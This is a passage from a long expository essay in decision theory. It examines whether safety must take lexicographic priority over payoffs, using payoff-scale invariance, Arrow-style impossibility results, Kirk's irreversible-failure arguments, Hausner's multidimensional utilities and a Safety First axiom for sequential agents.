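for payoffs of zero or more. Because u/(1 + u) never reaches 1, no payoff can make up for a loss of more than 0.001 in safety. Strategy D, with s = 0.9989 and u = 10, scores about 0.99981, just below A's 0.99983. Suppose the payoffs are in pounds and the analyst restates them in tens of pounds, so that A's 5 becomes 0.5 and D's 10 becomes 1. A now scores about 0.99933 and D scores 0.9994, and D is ahead. The culprit is the 1 in the denominator, which stood for one pound and now stands for ten. Replacing it with 0.1 restores the original scores. Kirk acknowledges that bounded and exponential utilities give up payoff-scale invariance, and regards them as coherent alternatives that pay for it with a natural regularity property. But the cost is small if the analyst can simply convert the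 constant along with the payoffs.

### When payoffs and failure share a scale

Suppose that A and B are business plans, their payoffs are profits in millions of pounds, and bankruptcy would cost £1,000 million. An analyst who restates the profits in thousands of pounds must restate the cost of bankruptcy too. Leaving it at 1000 would make B rank higher, but only because the analyst had mixed two units, so the result is no objection to the formula.

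If profits really grew a thousandfold while bankruptcy still cost £1 billion, the riskier plan would offer an extra £5 billion in return for a 0.9 percentage point increase in the risk of bankruptcy. Switching from A to B would seem sensible, but the stronger invariance rules it out because it treats a real increase in profits like a change of units.

The economist Amartya Sen gave a warning of this kind about people's welfare in 1977. If every welfare number doubles, everyone may be better off, or someone may have halved the unit of measurement. Requiring the social ranking to stay the same is reasonable if only the unit changed, but restrictive if people's welfare changed. *Measurement Scales and Welfarist Social Choice* (Morreau and Weymark, 2016) gives an example. Two people have welfare levels of 40 and 70 under policy x, and 50 and 50 under policy y. Society regards 25 as the minimum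 acceptable level. If both policies keep everyone at or above the minimum, it chooses the one with the larger total. Otherwise, it chooses the one whose worst-off person does better. At first both policies meet the minimum, so society chooses x, whose total is 110 compared with 100 for y.

Now suppose everyone's welfare really halves, so that x gives 20 and 35 and y gives 25 and 25. Under x one person has fallen below the minimum, so y wins. Finally, suppose someone halves the unit of measurement. The welfare numbers return to 40, 70, 50 and 50, but the minimum is now 50 in the new units, so y still wins. A rule that takes only the four welfare numbers as input must give the same answer in the first and last cases, so it must get one of those cases wrong.

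Morreau and Weymark's remedy is to make the scale part of the input. The ranking must stay the same when the numbers and the scale change together, but it may respond when the numbers change on a fixed scale, because then the payoffs themselves have changed. One can then choose any ranking that meets the other requirements on one scale, and invariance determines the ranking on every other scale.

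The same remedy applies to safety and payoffs. The value of failure corresponds to the minimum acceptable level, so M must change with the scale. The derivation of safety priority then fails at the step that uses the same V before and after an affine change. A strategy that yields 10 when failure means a loss of 1000 is in a different position from one that yields a million when failure still means a loss of 1000, and the ranking need not treat them alike.

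### When they do not

Sometimes, though, nobody knows where failure belongs on the scale of payoffs. The traveller's preferences among Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff fit utilities of 0, 3/4 and 1 and utilities of 1, 4 and 5 equally well, but we can't infer from them how bad the traveller considers a fatal crash. If one analyst sets the utility of a crash at −1000 on the first scale and another sets it at −1000 on the second, they have made different assumptions, because the second analyst's crash has a utility of only about −250 on the first scale. The two may rank a dangerous trip to Cardiff and a safer one to Amsterdam differently, although they have the same evidence about the traveller.

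The stronger invariance rules out such disagreements. If the data fix only the utilities of surviving outcomes, up to an affine change, a ranking that depends on anything more depends partly on something the analyst made up. Roberts (2006) reaches the related conclusion that, even without the Pareto principle, which makes society follow unanimous preferences, a social ranking of states can combine utility with other kinds of information only if utility levels are comparable between people. The probability of survival is similar, because it is information about a strategy that the utilities of surviving outcomes do not contain.

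But missing evidence is often easy to supply. Ask the traveller, or the firm, what probability of failure p would make a gamble for a payoff of 10 exactly as good as a sure 5. The answer determines M, since 5 = (1 − p) × 10 − p·M gives

M = 5/p − 10.

If p is one in a thousand, M is 4,990. If all payoffs are multiplied by 1,000, the same answer gives an M of 4,990,000, so the penalty scales with the payoffs. Getting an honest and stable answer about a very small probability is hard, but that is a measurement problem, and even a wide range of plausible values for M is much more informative than no value.

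An agent might also refuse the gamble at every positive p. Then no finite M exists, and failure can't be placed on the payoff scale. But the priority for safety comes from the refusal, which violates the continuity axiom of expected utility, and the argument about units gives it no further support.

An analyst who does not know M could decline to rank A against B and still rank C above A, because C is equally safe and pays more. Not knowing M therefore does not imply that the safer strategy must win. The derivation excludes this option from the start, because an evaluation that gives every strategy a real number ranks every pair. The stronger invariance is a good reason not to make up a penalty for failure, but a much weaker reason to give safety absolute priority.

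### The parallel with Arrow's theorem

Social choice theory, which studies how to combine many people's preferences into one ranking, met the same difficulty earlier. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more alternatives, no rule for turning individual rankings into a social ranking meets five conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* sets them out:

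- Universal domain: the rule accepts every possible combination of individual rankings.
- Ordering: the social ranking is complete and transitive.
- Weak Pareto principle: if everyone strictly prefers x to y, x ranks above y.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the social ranking of x and y depends only on how individuals rank those two.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no individual whose strict preferences always prevail.

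Rankings leave out how strongly people feel. Sen showed in 1970 that the impossibility remains even if we add this information, as long as nobody can compare it between people. Formally, each person's utility function u is unique only up to a change to au + b, where a > 0 and b can differ from person to person.

In a two-person example, alternative x gives the first person a utility of 5 and the second 8, while y gives them 10 and 7. The totals are 13 and 17, so y ranks higher. Dividing the first person's utilities by 10 describes that person's preferences equally well, but it changes the totals to 8.5 and 8, so x ranks higher. A social ranking that has to survive every such change cannot use the sizes of the gains and losses. Blackorby and Bossert prove this with the same kind of affine map that carried a payoff of 10 to a million. They show that, for a ranking of utility vectors, invariance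 to separate affine changes is equivalent to invariance to separate increasing functions.

They also state that the only remaining rankings that are continuous and satisfy the weak Pareto principle are strong dictatorships. In a strong dictatorship, one person's utility determines the entire social ranking, and other people's utilities don't count even when that person is indifferent. If we treat safety and performance as the two people, an evaluation that depends only on s is a strong dictatorship of safety.

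Arrow's own definition of a dictator is less extreme. It requires only that one person's strict preferences prevail, so other people may still break ties. The lexicographic order with safety first is a dictatorship in this sense, with performance breaking ties. In both settings, requiring continuity removes the tie-breaker's role.

In Sen's result everyone's utility scale is arbitrary, but safety is a probability and has a fixed scale from 0 to 1. Blackorby and Bossert's theorem leaves open who the dictator is, but for strategies performance cannot be the dictator, because the safer of two strategies with equal performance is strictly preferred.

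Social choice theorists usually escape the impossibility by allowing some comparison between people, and the Stanford Encyclopedia lists three kinds that are each sufficient. If levels of welfare are comparable, society can rank alternatives by the position of the worst-off person. If gains and losses are comparable, it can add up utilities. If only the zero point has a common meaning, such as a poverty line, society can count the people below that point and let one chosen person break ties. For strategies, the corresponding step is to place failure on the payoff scale. Fixing failure at zero was enough to make V = s·u a trade-off between safety and payoffs.

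### Criteria in place of people

Researchers have also applied Arrow's framework to a single person who weighs several criteria. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem*, Kenneth May used it in 1954 to explain why people's preferences between pairs of options often form a cycle, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. Someone who prefers whichever option is better on more criteria can have cyclic preferences, just as majority voting can produce them.

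Plott, Little and Parks (1975), in *Individual Choice when Objects have "Ordinal" Properties*, approach the same problem by asking what follows if the person's choices are transitive. They consider objects with properties that have an order but no meaningful distances, such as grades of good, fair and poor. By their own loose summary, one property must then dictate the choice, and the preference is lexicographic in that property. This is close to the result about strategies, but it treats every property as ordinal. A probability of failure carries more information than a grade, because 0.01 is ten times 0.001. Someone who knows both probabilities and can express how bad failure is in units of payoff has no reason to ignore the distance between them.

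The philosopher Susan Hurley objected to applying Arrow's theorem to moral criteria in this way. Different people can rank the same alternatives in many ways, so a voting rule must handle every combination of rankings. A moral criterion can rank given alternatives in only one way, so there is no reason to demand a procedure that covers the others. A similar objection applies to payoff-scale invariance when the value of failure stays fixed. A business plan has one set of profits, and a plan with profits a thousand times larger is a different plan. The same profits can always be restated in other units, but that also changes the value of failure.

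In 1976, Parks, and independently Kemp and Ng, proved versions of Arrow's theorem that avoid Hurley's objection because they consider only one combination of rankings. These versions replace independence with a neutrality condition: if everyone's preferences between x and y match their preferences between z and w, then society must rank the two pairs in the same way. Applied to strategies, neutrality would require the same verdict whenever one strategy is safer and the other performs better. If A ranks above B, then a strategy with s = 0.999 and u = 5 must also rank above one with s = 0.9989999 and u = 1,000,000.

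This version needs no change of units, but it assumes most of what the derivation was meant to prove. Anyone who thinks the size of a payoff or a risk can matter will reject neutrality. The economist Paul Samuelson ridiculed the original condition for a similar reason, using an example about redistributing chocolate. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives a parallel case with money. Whether money is taken from a rich person and given to a poor one or the other way round, one person gains and the other loses. The pattern of preferences is the same, so neutrality requires society to judge both transfers alike.

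## Does irreversible failure force the priority?

The arguments so far either assumed safety priority or derived it from an assumption about the units of payoff. Kirk's February 2026 paper on continuation and performance starts from something more basic, the irreversibility of failure. Kirk argues that when failure permanently ends the game, any well-posed evaluation has to put survival ahead of payoffs, even for an agent with no special attachment to safety. If that is right, the impossibility applies to everyone who risks bankruptcy or a meltdown, whatever they value.

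### Kirk's decomposition

Kirk studies dynamic games, in which players act repeatedly and their actions change a state, such as a bank's cash reserves. Some states form a failure set, which is absorbing: a game that enters it never leaves. Let T be the period in which this happens, with T = ∞ if it never does. The continuation profile of a strategy is Kirk's list of survival probabilities,

C = (P(T > 1), P(T > 2), P(T > 3), …).

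The performance u in the running example is the conditional payoff, the expected payoff given that T = ∞. Kirk's ranking is lexicographic and uses the conditional payoff only to break ties between identical profiles.

The reason for this separation is that play stops at failure, so the moves and payoffs up to that point don't determine what failure is worth. An analyst who wants an expected payoff for the whole game has to choose a value for failure, and the ranking can depend on that choice. For example, A beat B under a failure penalty of M = 1000, but at M = 100 B wins by 8.9 to 4.895, although the strategies, their risks and the payoffs of survivors are the same. Kirk calls such a number extrinsic to the game form, which is the set of rules that determine who can do what and how the state then changes.

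Kirk therefore places three conditions on an evaluation:

- Failure-completion invariance: changing the payoffs that an analyst assigns to what follows failure does not change the ranking.
- Survival locality: the value of a strategy depends only on what happens along the paths that avoid failure.
- Local expected-utility coherence: among strategies with the same continuation profile, the ranking agrees with expected utility conditional on survival.

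Kirk's main theorem concludes that any real-valued evaluation meeting these conditions must converge to the lexicographic ranking, with continuation first and performance second.

### An evaluation that ignores survival

A simple counterexample is V = u, the conditional payoff by itself. It meets all three conditions: it does not use payoffs after failure, it depends only on surviving paths, and it agrees with conditional expected utility when profiles are equal. Yet it gives survival no weight. It ranks B and D equal at 10, above C at 7 and A at 5, although B is about nine times as likely to fail as D. A strategy with a one-in-a-thousand chance of survival and a conditional payoff of 11 would rank above all four.

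Computer scientists have studied this evaluation for its own sake. *Maximizing the Conditional Expected Reward for Reaching the Goal* (Baier, Klein and colleagues, 2017) gives an example in which an agent can either go straight to a goal or gamble. Each gamble fails permanently half the time. Otherwise it adds 1 to the reward and returns the agent to the same choice. An agent that plans n gambles before heading for the goal reaches it with probability 1/2ⁿ, and earns a reward of n if it does.

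| Planned gambles | Chance of reaching the goal | Reward given success | Expected utility, M = 0 | Expected utility, M = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 2 | 0.5 | −1 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 3 | 0.375 | −1.375 |
| 10 | 1/1024 | 10 | about 0.01 | about −1.99 |

The conditional reward grows without bound while the chance of success shrinks towards zero, so there is always a reason to plan another gamble. Under expected utility, gambling is worthwhile when M is below 1, and heading straight for the goal is best when M is above 1.

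Baier and colleagues also add a fair coin toss at the start. The agent either reaches the goal with a fixed reward r or arrives at the choice between gambling and stopping. To maximize conditional reward, an agent that arrives at the choice should gamble r + 2 times. It should therefore gamble twice if r is 0 and twelve times if r is 10, even though it can no longer receive r. The independence axiom of expected utility rules out this kind of dependence on a branch that did not occur.

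The theorem can't be repaired by requiring an evaluation to favour the safer of two strategies with the same conditional payoff, because survival locality forbids this. Suppose a strategy E has the same distribution of payoffs as A among the paths that survive, but survives only half the time. Locality makes A and E equally good, because their surviving paths differ only in how likely they are. Kirk's ranking puts A above E, so it violates locality, one of the conditions that are supposed to imply it.

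On a weaker reading, locality applies only to strategies with identical continuation profiles. This removes the contradiction, but the conditions then allow almost any comparison between strategies that differ in safety. A ranking that put the more dangerous strategy first and broke ties by conditional payoff would satisfy them. When payoffs are positive, so would V = s·u, which trades safety against performance without using payoffs after failure. Invariance requires only that the ranking stay the same whatever payoff an analyst assigns to failure. The formula meets this requirement even if, as Kirk could object, it implicitly values failure at zero.

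### Survival past each horizon

Kirk's first criterion is itself a list of numbers, and comparing such lists from the earliest period onwards gives odd results when failure is irreversible. Suppose one strategy survives the first period with probability 0.99 and then has a 0.5 chance of failing in each later period. Its profile is 0.99, 0.495, 0.2475 and so on, so it is certain to fail eventually. Another strategy survives the first period with probability 0.98 and runs no risk after that. Kirk's ranking places the strategy that is certain to fail above the other, because its probability of surviving the first period is higher.

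The doomed strategy also has no conditional payoff, because permanent survival has probability zero. Kirk shows that the decomposition agrees with expected utility among strategies with equal profiles, but explicitly assumes that permanent survival has positive probability. Two doomed strategies with the same profile would tie on the first criterion and have no value on the second.

Even if payoffs play no part, no real-valued function can also represent the order by horizon when the set of attainable profiles is rich enough. Suppose a game has two periods, the probability of surviving the first can be anything from 0.98 to 0.99, and the probability of surviving both can independently be anything from 0.5 to 0.97. Debreu's counting argument then applies, with survival past the first period in the role of safety and survival past both in the role of performance. An agent who ranked these profiles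 in Kirk's way therefore could not represent the ranking with one real number, although an agent who cared only about the probability of never failing could use V = s.

One of Kirk's definitions, continuation monotonicity, is weaker. It requires one strategy to rank above another if the first is at least as likely to survive past every period and more likely to survive past some period. If we ignore payoffs, a weighted sum such as P(T > 1)/2 + P(T > 2)/4 satisfies this in the two-period game. It gives the profile (0.99, 0.50) a score of 0.62 and the profile (0.98, 0.97) a score of about 0.73, which reverses Kirk's order. One can therefore care about survival at every horizon without putting the earliest horizon first.

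### The trilemma

In a second argument, which does not rely on the three conditions, Kirk considers a sequence of evaluations V¹, V², V³ and so on, and asks what they must look like to enforce the priority of survival.

Proposition 4 assumes that every evaluation in the sequence is continuous, has payoff-scale invariance, and ranks strategies with better continuation profiles higher. It concludes that no evaluation can trade small gains in survival for large gains in performance at a fixed rate, and that performance becomes irrelevant when profiles differ. If safety is the single number s, the assumption about profiles is the same as safety priority. Each evaluation then gives safety full priority by assumption, and continuity prevents it from responding to performance when safety and performance vary freely. This argument uses neither the sequence nor payoff-scale invariance.

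In a proof sketch, Kirk argues instead from payoff-scale invariance. Kirk considers two strategies with the same continuation profile, notes that a change of scale cannot reverse their order, and infers that no fixed exchange rate between survival and performance is possible. The sketch has a gap, because comparing equally safe strategies gives no information about such a rate. The result requires applying the invariance to strategies with different safety levels, as in the derivation that turned a payoff of 10 into a million.

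Proposition 5 uses a different assumption, called vanishing-gap continuation priority. It requires that for every ε > 0 there is a point in the sequence after which every evaluation ranks the safer of two strategies higher, whatever their payoffs, as long as their survival probabilities differ by at most ε at every horizon. The proposition also assumes continuity and payoff-scale invariance, but its conclusion is the first assumption with ε renamed Δ. The proof sketch only sets ε equal to Δ and doesn't use the other two conditions.

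The assumption is also much stronger than its name suggests. ε can be any positive number, including 1, and two probabilities never differ by more than 1. So from some point on, every evaluation in the sequence gives safety priority whether the gap between the probabilities is large or small.

Restricting the assumption to small gaps would not weaken it much. Suppose we assume only that V gives priority to the safer strategy when two safety levels differ by at most 0.001. Let A have a safety level of 0.999 and B a level of 0.990. If there are strategies at 0.998, 0.997 and so on down to 0.991, then A scores higher than the strategy at 0.998, which scores higher than the one at 0.997, and after nine steps the chain reaches B. Priority over small gaps therefore implies priority over any larger gap that attainable strategies divide into small enough steps.

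A weaker condition requires only that, for each pair of strategies, the safer one ranks higher from some point in the sequence onward, and that point can differ from pair to pair. The penalty formula satisfies this condition as M rises without limit, and Kirk's definition of convergence to the lexicographic order also works pair by pair. Vanishing-gap priority requires a single point that works for all pairs, and no finite penalty can provide one when safety levels can be arbitrarily close together.

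Kirk summarises the propositions as a trilemma in which any evaluation that responds to performance must give up continuity, payoff-scale invariance or vanishing-gap priority. Kirk grants that dropping any one of the three leaves coherent alternatives, and gives examples of each. But the earlier counting and continuity arguments show that these options differ greatly in what they offer when safety and performance vary freely.

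| Requirement dropped | Kirk's examples | Response to performance if the other two remain |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff-scale invariance | Bounded or exponential utility | None |
| Continuity | Discontinuous criteria | At countably many safety levels at most |
| Vanishing-gap priority | Thresholds and satisficing, which accepts any option that is good enough | Possible at every safety level |

Bounded utility gives up the priority on safety as well as payoff-scale invariance. Under the earlier formula V = s + 0.001 × u/(1 + u), a strategy with s = 0.99895 and u = 10 scores about 0.99986, higher than the safer strategy A, which scores 0.99983. The conflict is between continuity and priority, and it does not depend on payoff-scale invariance.

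### The value of failure as a preference

Kirk's starting point survives these tests. The ranking of A and B does depend on the value of failure, which the rules of the game don't set. Expected utility theory treats that value as a preference, which we can find by asking an agent about gambles, as with the traveller. Agents with different preferences can therefore rank A and B differently. An agent who would accept up to a 4.5 per cent chance of failure to replace a sure 5 with a payoff of 10 has an M of about 100 and should choose B. One who would accept no more than about 0.5 per cent has an M of about 1000 and should choose A.

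Economists who study risks to life have long worked this way. Rosen (1988), in *The Value of Changes in Life Expectancy*, assigns a constant utility to not surviving and then subtracts that constant from the utility of every outcome, so that death has utility zero. This changes no choice, because only the difference between life and death matters. For the penalty formula, the same step gives

V + M = s·(u + M).

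Ranking strategies by s·(u + M) is the same as ranking them by V, because the penalty is now included in the payoffs of survivors. An analyst may therefore set the payoff of failure to zero, provided the other payoffs measure how much better survival is than failure.

Setting failure to zero is a mistake if the other payoffs stay on a scale with an arbitrary zero point. Hall and Jones (2007), in *The Value of Life and the Rise in Health Spending*, credit Rosen with the point that adding a constant to utility, which is harmless in most economic models, changes choices when survival is at stake. In their model, lifetime utility is life expectancy multiplied by utility per year. A larger constant makes each extra year more valuable compared with extra consumption, so people spend more on health. Kirk's January 2026 paper, *Irreversible Failure Reverses the Value of Information*, sets all payoffs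 after collapse to zero. Kirk's February paper calls this kind of completion extrinsic.

We can estimate the constant from what people pay to reduce small risks. If 1,000 people each pay $2,000 to lower their risk of death by one in a thousand, together they pay $2 million to prevent one expected death. Hall and Jones cite estimates of this value from about $2 million to $9 million, a wide range that still excludes both zero and infinity. At the lower figure, a person would pay about $200 to avoid a one in ten thousand risk of death, and at the higher figure about $900.

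The same method extends to extinction, the most irreversible failure. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) starts from a value of $10 million per life, which implies that a person would pay $100,000, more than a year's GDP per person, to avoid a 1 per cent risk of death. In most of the model's scenarios, spending at least 1 per cent of GDP a year on reducing the existential risk from AI is justified, even if future generations count for nothing. The amounts people would pay to avoid small personal risks may be a poor guide to how bad extinction would be. That would be a reason to choose a different M, perhaps a far larger one, but it would not show that no M exists.

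M cannot always be inferred from behaviour, though. If the probability of failure is fixed, an observer can learn nothing about M from a person's bets, because raising the penalty lowers the expected utility of every bet by the same amount. Choices that change the probability of failure are more informative. The economists Jacques Drèze and Edi Karni have claimed that when people can influence events, an observer can separate their beliefs from utilities that depend on which event occurs. Baccelli (2019), in *Moral Hazard, the Savage Framework, and State-Dependent Utility*, argues that this is generally not possible if the observer sees only the bets and not the actions by which people influence events. An outsider watching a reckless firm may be unable to tell whether its managers think bankruptcy is unlikely or don't mind it much. This difficulty does not arise with A and B, because their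 safety levels are known and one can ask about gambles with stated probabilities.

### Whether the value lies outside the game

Kirk answers the expected-utility reply by arguing that a preference about failure is not part of the game form. The game form fixes the probability of survival under each strategy but not the value of failure, so an evaluation intrinsic to the game should not use that value.

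But game theorists ordinarily use "game form" for a game without its payoffs, so the payoffs of 5 and 10 for surviving under A and B are outside it too. Like the value of failure, they express what an agent wants, and an analyst has to learn them from the agent. If being outside the game form disqualified the value of failure, it would also disqualify performance, and Kirk's second criterion could not be applied.

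In many cases, the people involved outlast the game and can still receive a payoff after failure. This weakens a reply Kirk could make, that failure leaves no game in which to receive one. In Kirk's own model of a bank run, depositors who have not withdrawn when the bank fails get a liquidation payoff, which is less than the bank promised them. That payoff is part of the condition under which a nervous depositor withdraws early, so an evaluation that ignored it would miss part of the reason for running to the bank.

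Death is a better case for Kirk, since the agent does not survive it. Hammond (1997) addressed this problem long before Kirk, in *Subjectively Expected State-Independent Utility on State-Dependent Consequence Domains*. Standard theories of subjective expected utility assume that the same consequences are possible in every state, which makes no sense when one state is the agent's death. Hammond nevertheless uses decision trees to derive probabilities and utilities for such cases, and gives a consequence the same utility in every state where it can occur. So the fact that different consequences are possible in life and in death does not by itself rule out expected utility.

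Irreversibility is also a poor measure of how much is at stake. Suppose a ruler who taxes a province with restraint collects 1 each year and values each year's revenue at 0.9 times the previous year's, so the whole stream is worth 10. Plundering the province yields 12 at once but destroys it for good. Plunder still pays better unless the ruler assigns the province's destruction an additional cost of more than 2.

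Kirk (2025), in *Sustainable Exploitation Equilibria for Dynamic Games with Irreversible Failure*, studies relationships of this kind and gets survival first from a finite penalty. The theorem assumes that a completely safe action is always available, that payoffs in any period lie between −ū and ū, and that every unsafe action carries at least some minimum probability p* of failure. An unsafe action then yields at most ū − M·p* in the current period and a safe one at least −ū. The safe action comes out ahead in this comparison whenever

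M > 2ū/p*.

With ū = 10 and a minimum risk of 1 per cent, a penalty above 2,000 is enough, but with a minimum risk of one in ten thousand, it has to exceed 200,000. The priority here comes from the size of the penalty and the gap in risk between safe and unsafe actions. If unsafe actions can carry arbitrarily small risks, p* is zero and the formula gives no finite bound.

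## Ranking by a list of numbers instead of one

When unsafe actions can carry arbitrarily small risks, no finite penalty guarantees that safety comes first. An agent can still get that guarantee, and keep most of expected utility theory, by ranking strategies with a list of numbers instead of one. The mathematician Melvin Hausner showed how in "Multidimensional utilities", a chapter in the 1954 book that also contains Debreu's counting argument.

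### Hausner's theorem

Hausner dropped the continuity axiom and kept completeness, transitivity and independence. As Shakerinava and colleagues state the result, a ranking of lotteries satisfies these three axioms if and only if some function gives each lottery a list of real numbers with two properties:

- Of two lotteries, the better one has the higher list in lexicographic order.
- Each number in a lottery's list is the average of the corresponding numbers for its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

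If the ranking also satisfies continuity, a list of length one is enough, and the result is the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem.

Two numbers are enough for the running example. Give a surviving outcome with payoff x the pair (0, x), and give failure the pair (−1, 0). A strategy with safety level s and performance u then has the pair

(s − 1, s·u).

| Strategy | s | u | First number | Second number |
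|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.999 | 5 | −0.001 | 4.995 |
| B | 0.99 | 10 | −0.01 | 9.9 |
| C | 0.999 | 7 | −0.001 | 6.993 |
| D | 0.9989 | 10 | −0.0011 | 9.989 |

The order is C, A, D, B, as safety priority and payoff sensitivity require. The first number is minus the probability of failure. Shakerinava and colleagues describe the second as the expected utility given safety, but their formula multiplies that by the probability of safety. The difference never affects the ranking, because the second number matters only between equally safe strategies. It does affect whether a random mix of two strategies scores the average of their scores. A fair coin toss between A and B has a second number of 7.4475, halfway between 4.995 and 9.9, but its expected utility given safety is about 7.49, slightly below the midpoint of 7.5.

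The penalty formula combines the same two numbers into one by multiplying the first by M and adding the second, which gives V = s·u − (1 − s)·M. Hausner's representation keeps them separate.

A finite list is enough when there are finitely many outcomes, but an endless series of catastrophes, each infinitely worse than the one before, needs a separate place in the list for every catastrophe. *Representation of strongly independent preorders by vector-valued functions* (McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas, 2017) gives a general version in which the places can come from any ordered set, provided that any two different lists have a first place where they differ.

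### Exchange rates in a list

A von Neumann–Morgenstern utility is unique up to a change from u to au + b, with a positive. Hausner's lists allow more freedom. For a pair (x, y), the allowed changes are

x′ = a·x + b

y′ = c·x + d·y + e,

where a and d are positive and the other constants can be anything. The multipliers form a matrix with rows (a, 0) and (c, d). Mathematicians call such a matrix lower triangular, because every entry above the diagonal is zero. For longer lists the pattern is the same: any multiple of an earlier number may go into a later one, but never the other way round.

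If c = 1000 and the other constants leave everything else unchanged, the second number becomes the penalty score at M = 1000. The pairs are now (−0.001, 5.993) for C, (−0.001, 3.995) for A, (−0.0011, 8.889) for D and (−0.01, −0.1) for B. The ranking is the same as before, because strategies that tie on the first number have the same amount added to their second. Failure has moved from (−1, 0) to (−1, −1000), and setting c = −1,000,000 would make its second number 1,000,000 without changing the ranking. The list therefore sets no exchange rate between safety and performance, and contains no information about how much payoff failure is worth. Kirk wanted an evaluation with this property, which here comes from giving failure absolute priority.

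The top right corner must be zero because adding even a tiny multiple of payoff to the first number sets a finite exchange rate between safety and payoff. For example, if we add 0.001 times the second number to the first, A's first number becomes 0.003995 and D's becomes 0.008889, which puts D ahead.

Changing the scale of payoffs is also an allowed change. Multiplying every payoff by k and then adding m changes the second number from s·u to k·s·u + m·s. Since s = x + 1, this equals k·y + m·x + m, which has the required form. A ranking by such pairs therefore has payoff-scale invariance without any separate assumption.

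### Rankings with gaps

McCarthy and colleagues also drop completeness, which Hausner kept. They show that a transitive ranking satisfies a strong form of independence if and only if a collection of these lists represents it. This means that one strategy is at least as good as another when every list in the collection ranks it at least as high.

Suppose a firm has two advisers. One ranks strategies lexicographically, and the other uses the penalty formula with M = 500. Both put C above A, C above B and D above B, so the firm can adopt those comparisons. They disagree on how to rank A and B, A and D, and C and D, so the firm leaves those pairs unranked. An analyst who won't compare A with B because M is unknown also has a ranking of this type, with one list for each plausible value of M.

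The averaging property makes these results informative. McCarthy and colleagues also prove that, if the numbers don't have to be averages, collections of lists can represent any transitive ranking, even one that violates independence. Independence allows an analyst to calculate a strategy's numbers from those of its outcomes.

### One outcome with absolute priority

Hausner's theorem leaves open how long the lists must be and what the numbers mean. Shakerinava and colleagues answer both questions for a single unsafe outcome. Their Safety First axiom requires every lottery with a positive probability of the unsafe outcome to rank below every lottery with none. They keep continuity for lotteries among safe outcomes and assume that at least two safe outcomes differ in value.

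The axiom conflicts with continuity over all lotteries, because no mixture of a sure 10 and catastrophe is exactly as good as a sure 5. The theorem is that the ranking can then be represented by two numbers for each outcome, with (0, u) for a safe outcome of utility u and (−1, 0) for the unsafe one.

Safety First and independence together imply safety priority. Safety First alone seems weaker, because it compares only strategies that carry some risk with strategies that carry none. It doesn't directly rank A, which fails with probability 0.001, against B, which fails with probability 0.01. But both strategies contain a 0.001 chance of failure, which we can set aside as a common part. The rest of A is safe, while the rest of B fails with probability 0.009/0.999, or about 0.9 per cent. Safety First ranks the rest of A higher, and by independence, restoring the common part cannot change the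 order. The published proof cites only Safety First for this step, but the step needs both axioms.

Someone who thinks complete safety is special might refuse every gamble that introduces a risk of catastrophe where there was none, yet accept an increase in that risk from 1 per cent to 1.01 per cent for a large enough payoff. These preferences violate independence as well as continuity, so Hausner's theorem does not cover them.

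### Sequences of events

In a sequential problem, an outcome is a series of events, such as a firm's results year by year. Shakerinava and colleagues add a Memorylessness axiom. Under this axiom, each event either leaves the agent's preferences over the future unchanged or is terminal, in which case nothing afterwards makes any difference.

A formula then gives the value of a whole sequence step by step from the end. Suppose the future after some event has the pair (x, y), and the event itself is safe, not terminal and worth a reward r. The pair for the event followed by that future is

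(x, (1 + x)·r + γ·y),

where γ is a positive multiplier that discounts later rewards and may differ between events. The factor 1 + x is the probability that the future is safe.

For example, suppose an agent earns 4 now and then has a 0.1 chance of catastrophe. If it survives, it earns 6 and stops. The future has the pair (−0.1, 5.4). With γ = 1, the whole sequence has the pair (−0.1, 0.9 × 4 + 5.4), which is (−0.1, 9). The second number is the total reward of 10 times the 0.9 probability of surviving to the end. Adding the expected rewards would give 9.4, because that counts the first reward even in runs that end in catastrophe.

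The formula does not discount the first number, so a catastrophe in the distant future is as bad as one tomorrow, even after a long run of profits. This follows from treating all unsafe sequences as equally bad. A safe event followed by a catastrophe must still have a first number of −1, and any multiplier other than 1 would change that. Kirk's ranking, by contrast, can favour a strategy that postpones an inevitable catastrophe.

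### The grid example

In Shakerinava and colleagues' grid, the agent has four steps. The rewards are on grey squares. Each time the agent leaves a green, red or blue square, it has a 0.1 chance of becoming unsafe. A route that leaves one coloured square has a safety level of 0.9, and a route that leaves two has 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

Suppose that from the green square, the agent's left route leaves one coloured square and earns 1, while the right route leaves two and earns 100. From the red square, both routes leave one coloured square, and the rewards are again 1 and 100.

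| Start | Route | Safety level | Pair | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | Left | 0.9 | (−0.1, 0.9) | Left |
| Green | Right | 0.81 | (−0.19, 81) | |
| Red | Left | 0.9 | (−0.1, 0.9) | |
| Red | Right | 0.9 | (−0.1, 90) | Right |

A finite penalty M can produce the same choices in this small example. From green, the left route scores 0.9 − 0.1M and the right route 81 − 0.19M, so any M above 890 sends the agent left. If the large reward were 1,000, M would have to exceed 8,990. Shakerinava and colleagues accept that a single reward may suffice when the environment is known and fixed. The designer can choose the pair, however, before knowing which routes and rewards the agent will meet.

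Shakerinava and colleagues prove that, in a problem with finitely many states and actions, an agent with these preferences has a fixed deterministic policy that is best from every starting state. The policy always takes the same action in a given state, whatever happened earlier. By contrast, an agent that maximises payoff subject to a limit on risk may have to randomise.

Their published theorem does not quite cover the safety case, because it assumes that every multiplier is below 1, as in ordinary discounting, and the multiplier on safety is exactly 1. A short argument fills the gap. Let v be the lowest achievable probability of catastrophe from the current state, with v = 1 once catastrophe has happened. In each state, keep only the actions that leave the expected value of v unchanged. Under any policy that uses only these actions, the expected value of v stays at its starting value,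 v₀. The probability that catastrophe has already happened never exceeds this expectation, because v equals 1 whenever it has. The policy's total risk is therefore at most v₀, the lowest possible. The agent can then choose among the remaining actions by discounted payoff, and the standard theorem for a single reward gives a fixed deterministic policy.

Giving up continuity therefore makes the mathematics only slightly less convenient. The more serious objection is that the payoffs may almost never affect what the agent does.

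### When safety levels never tie

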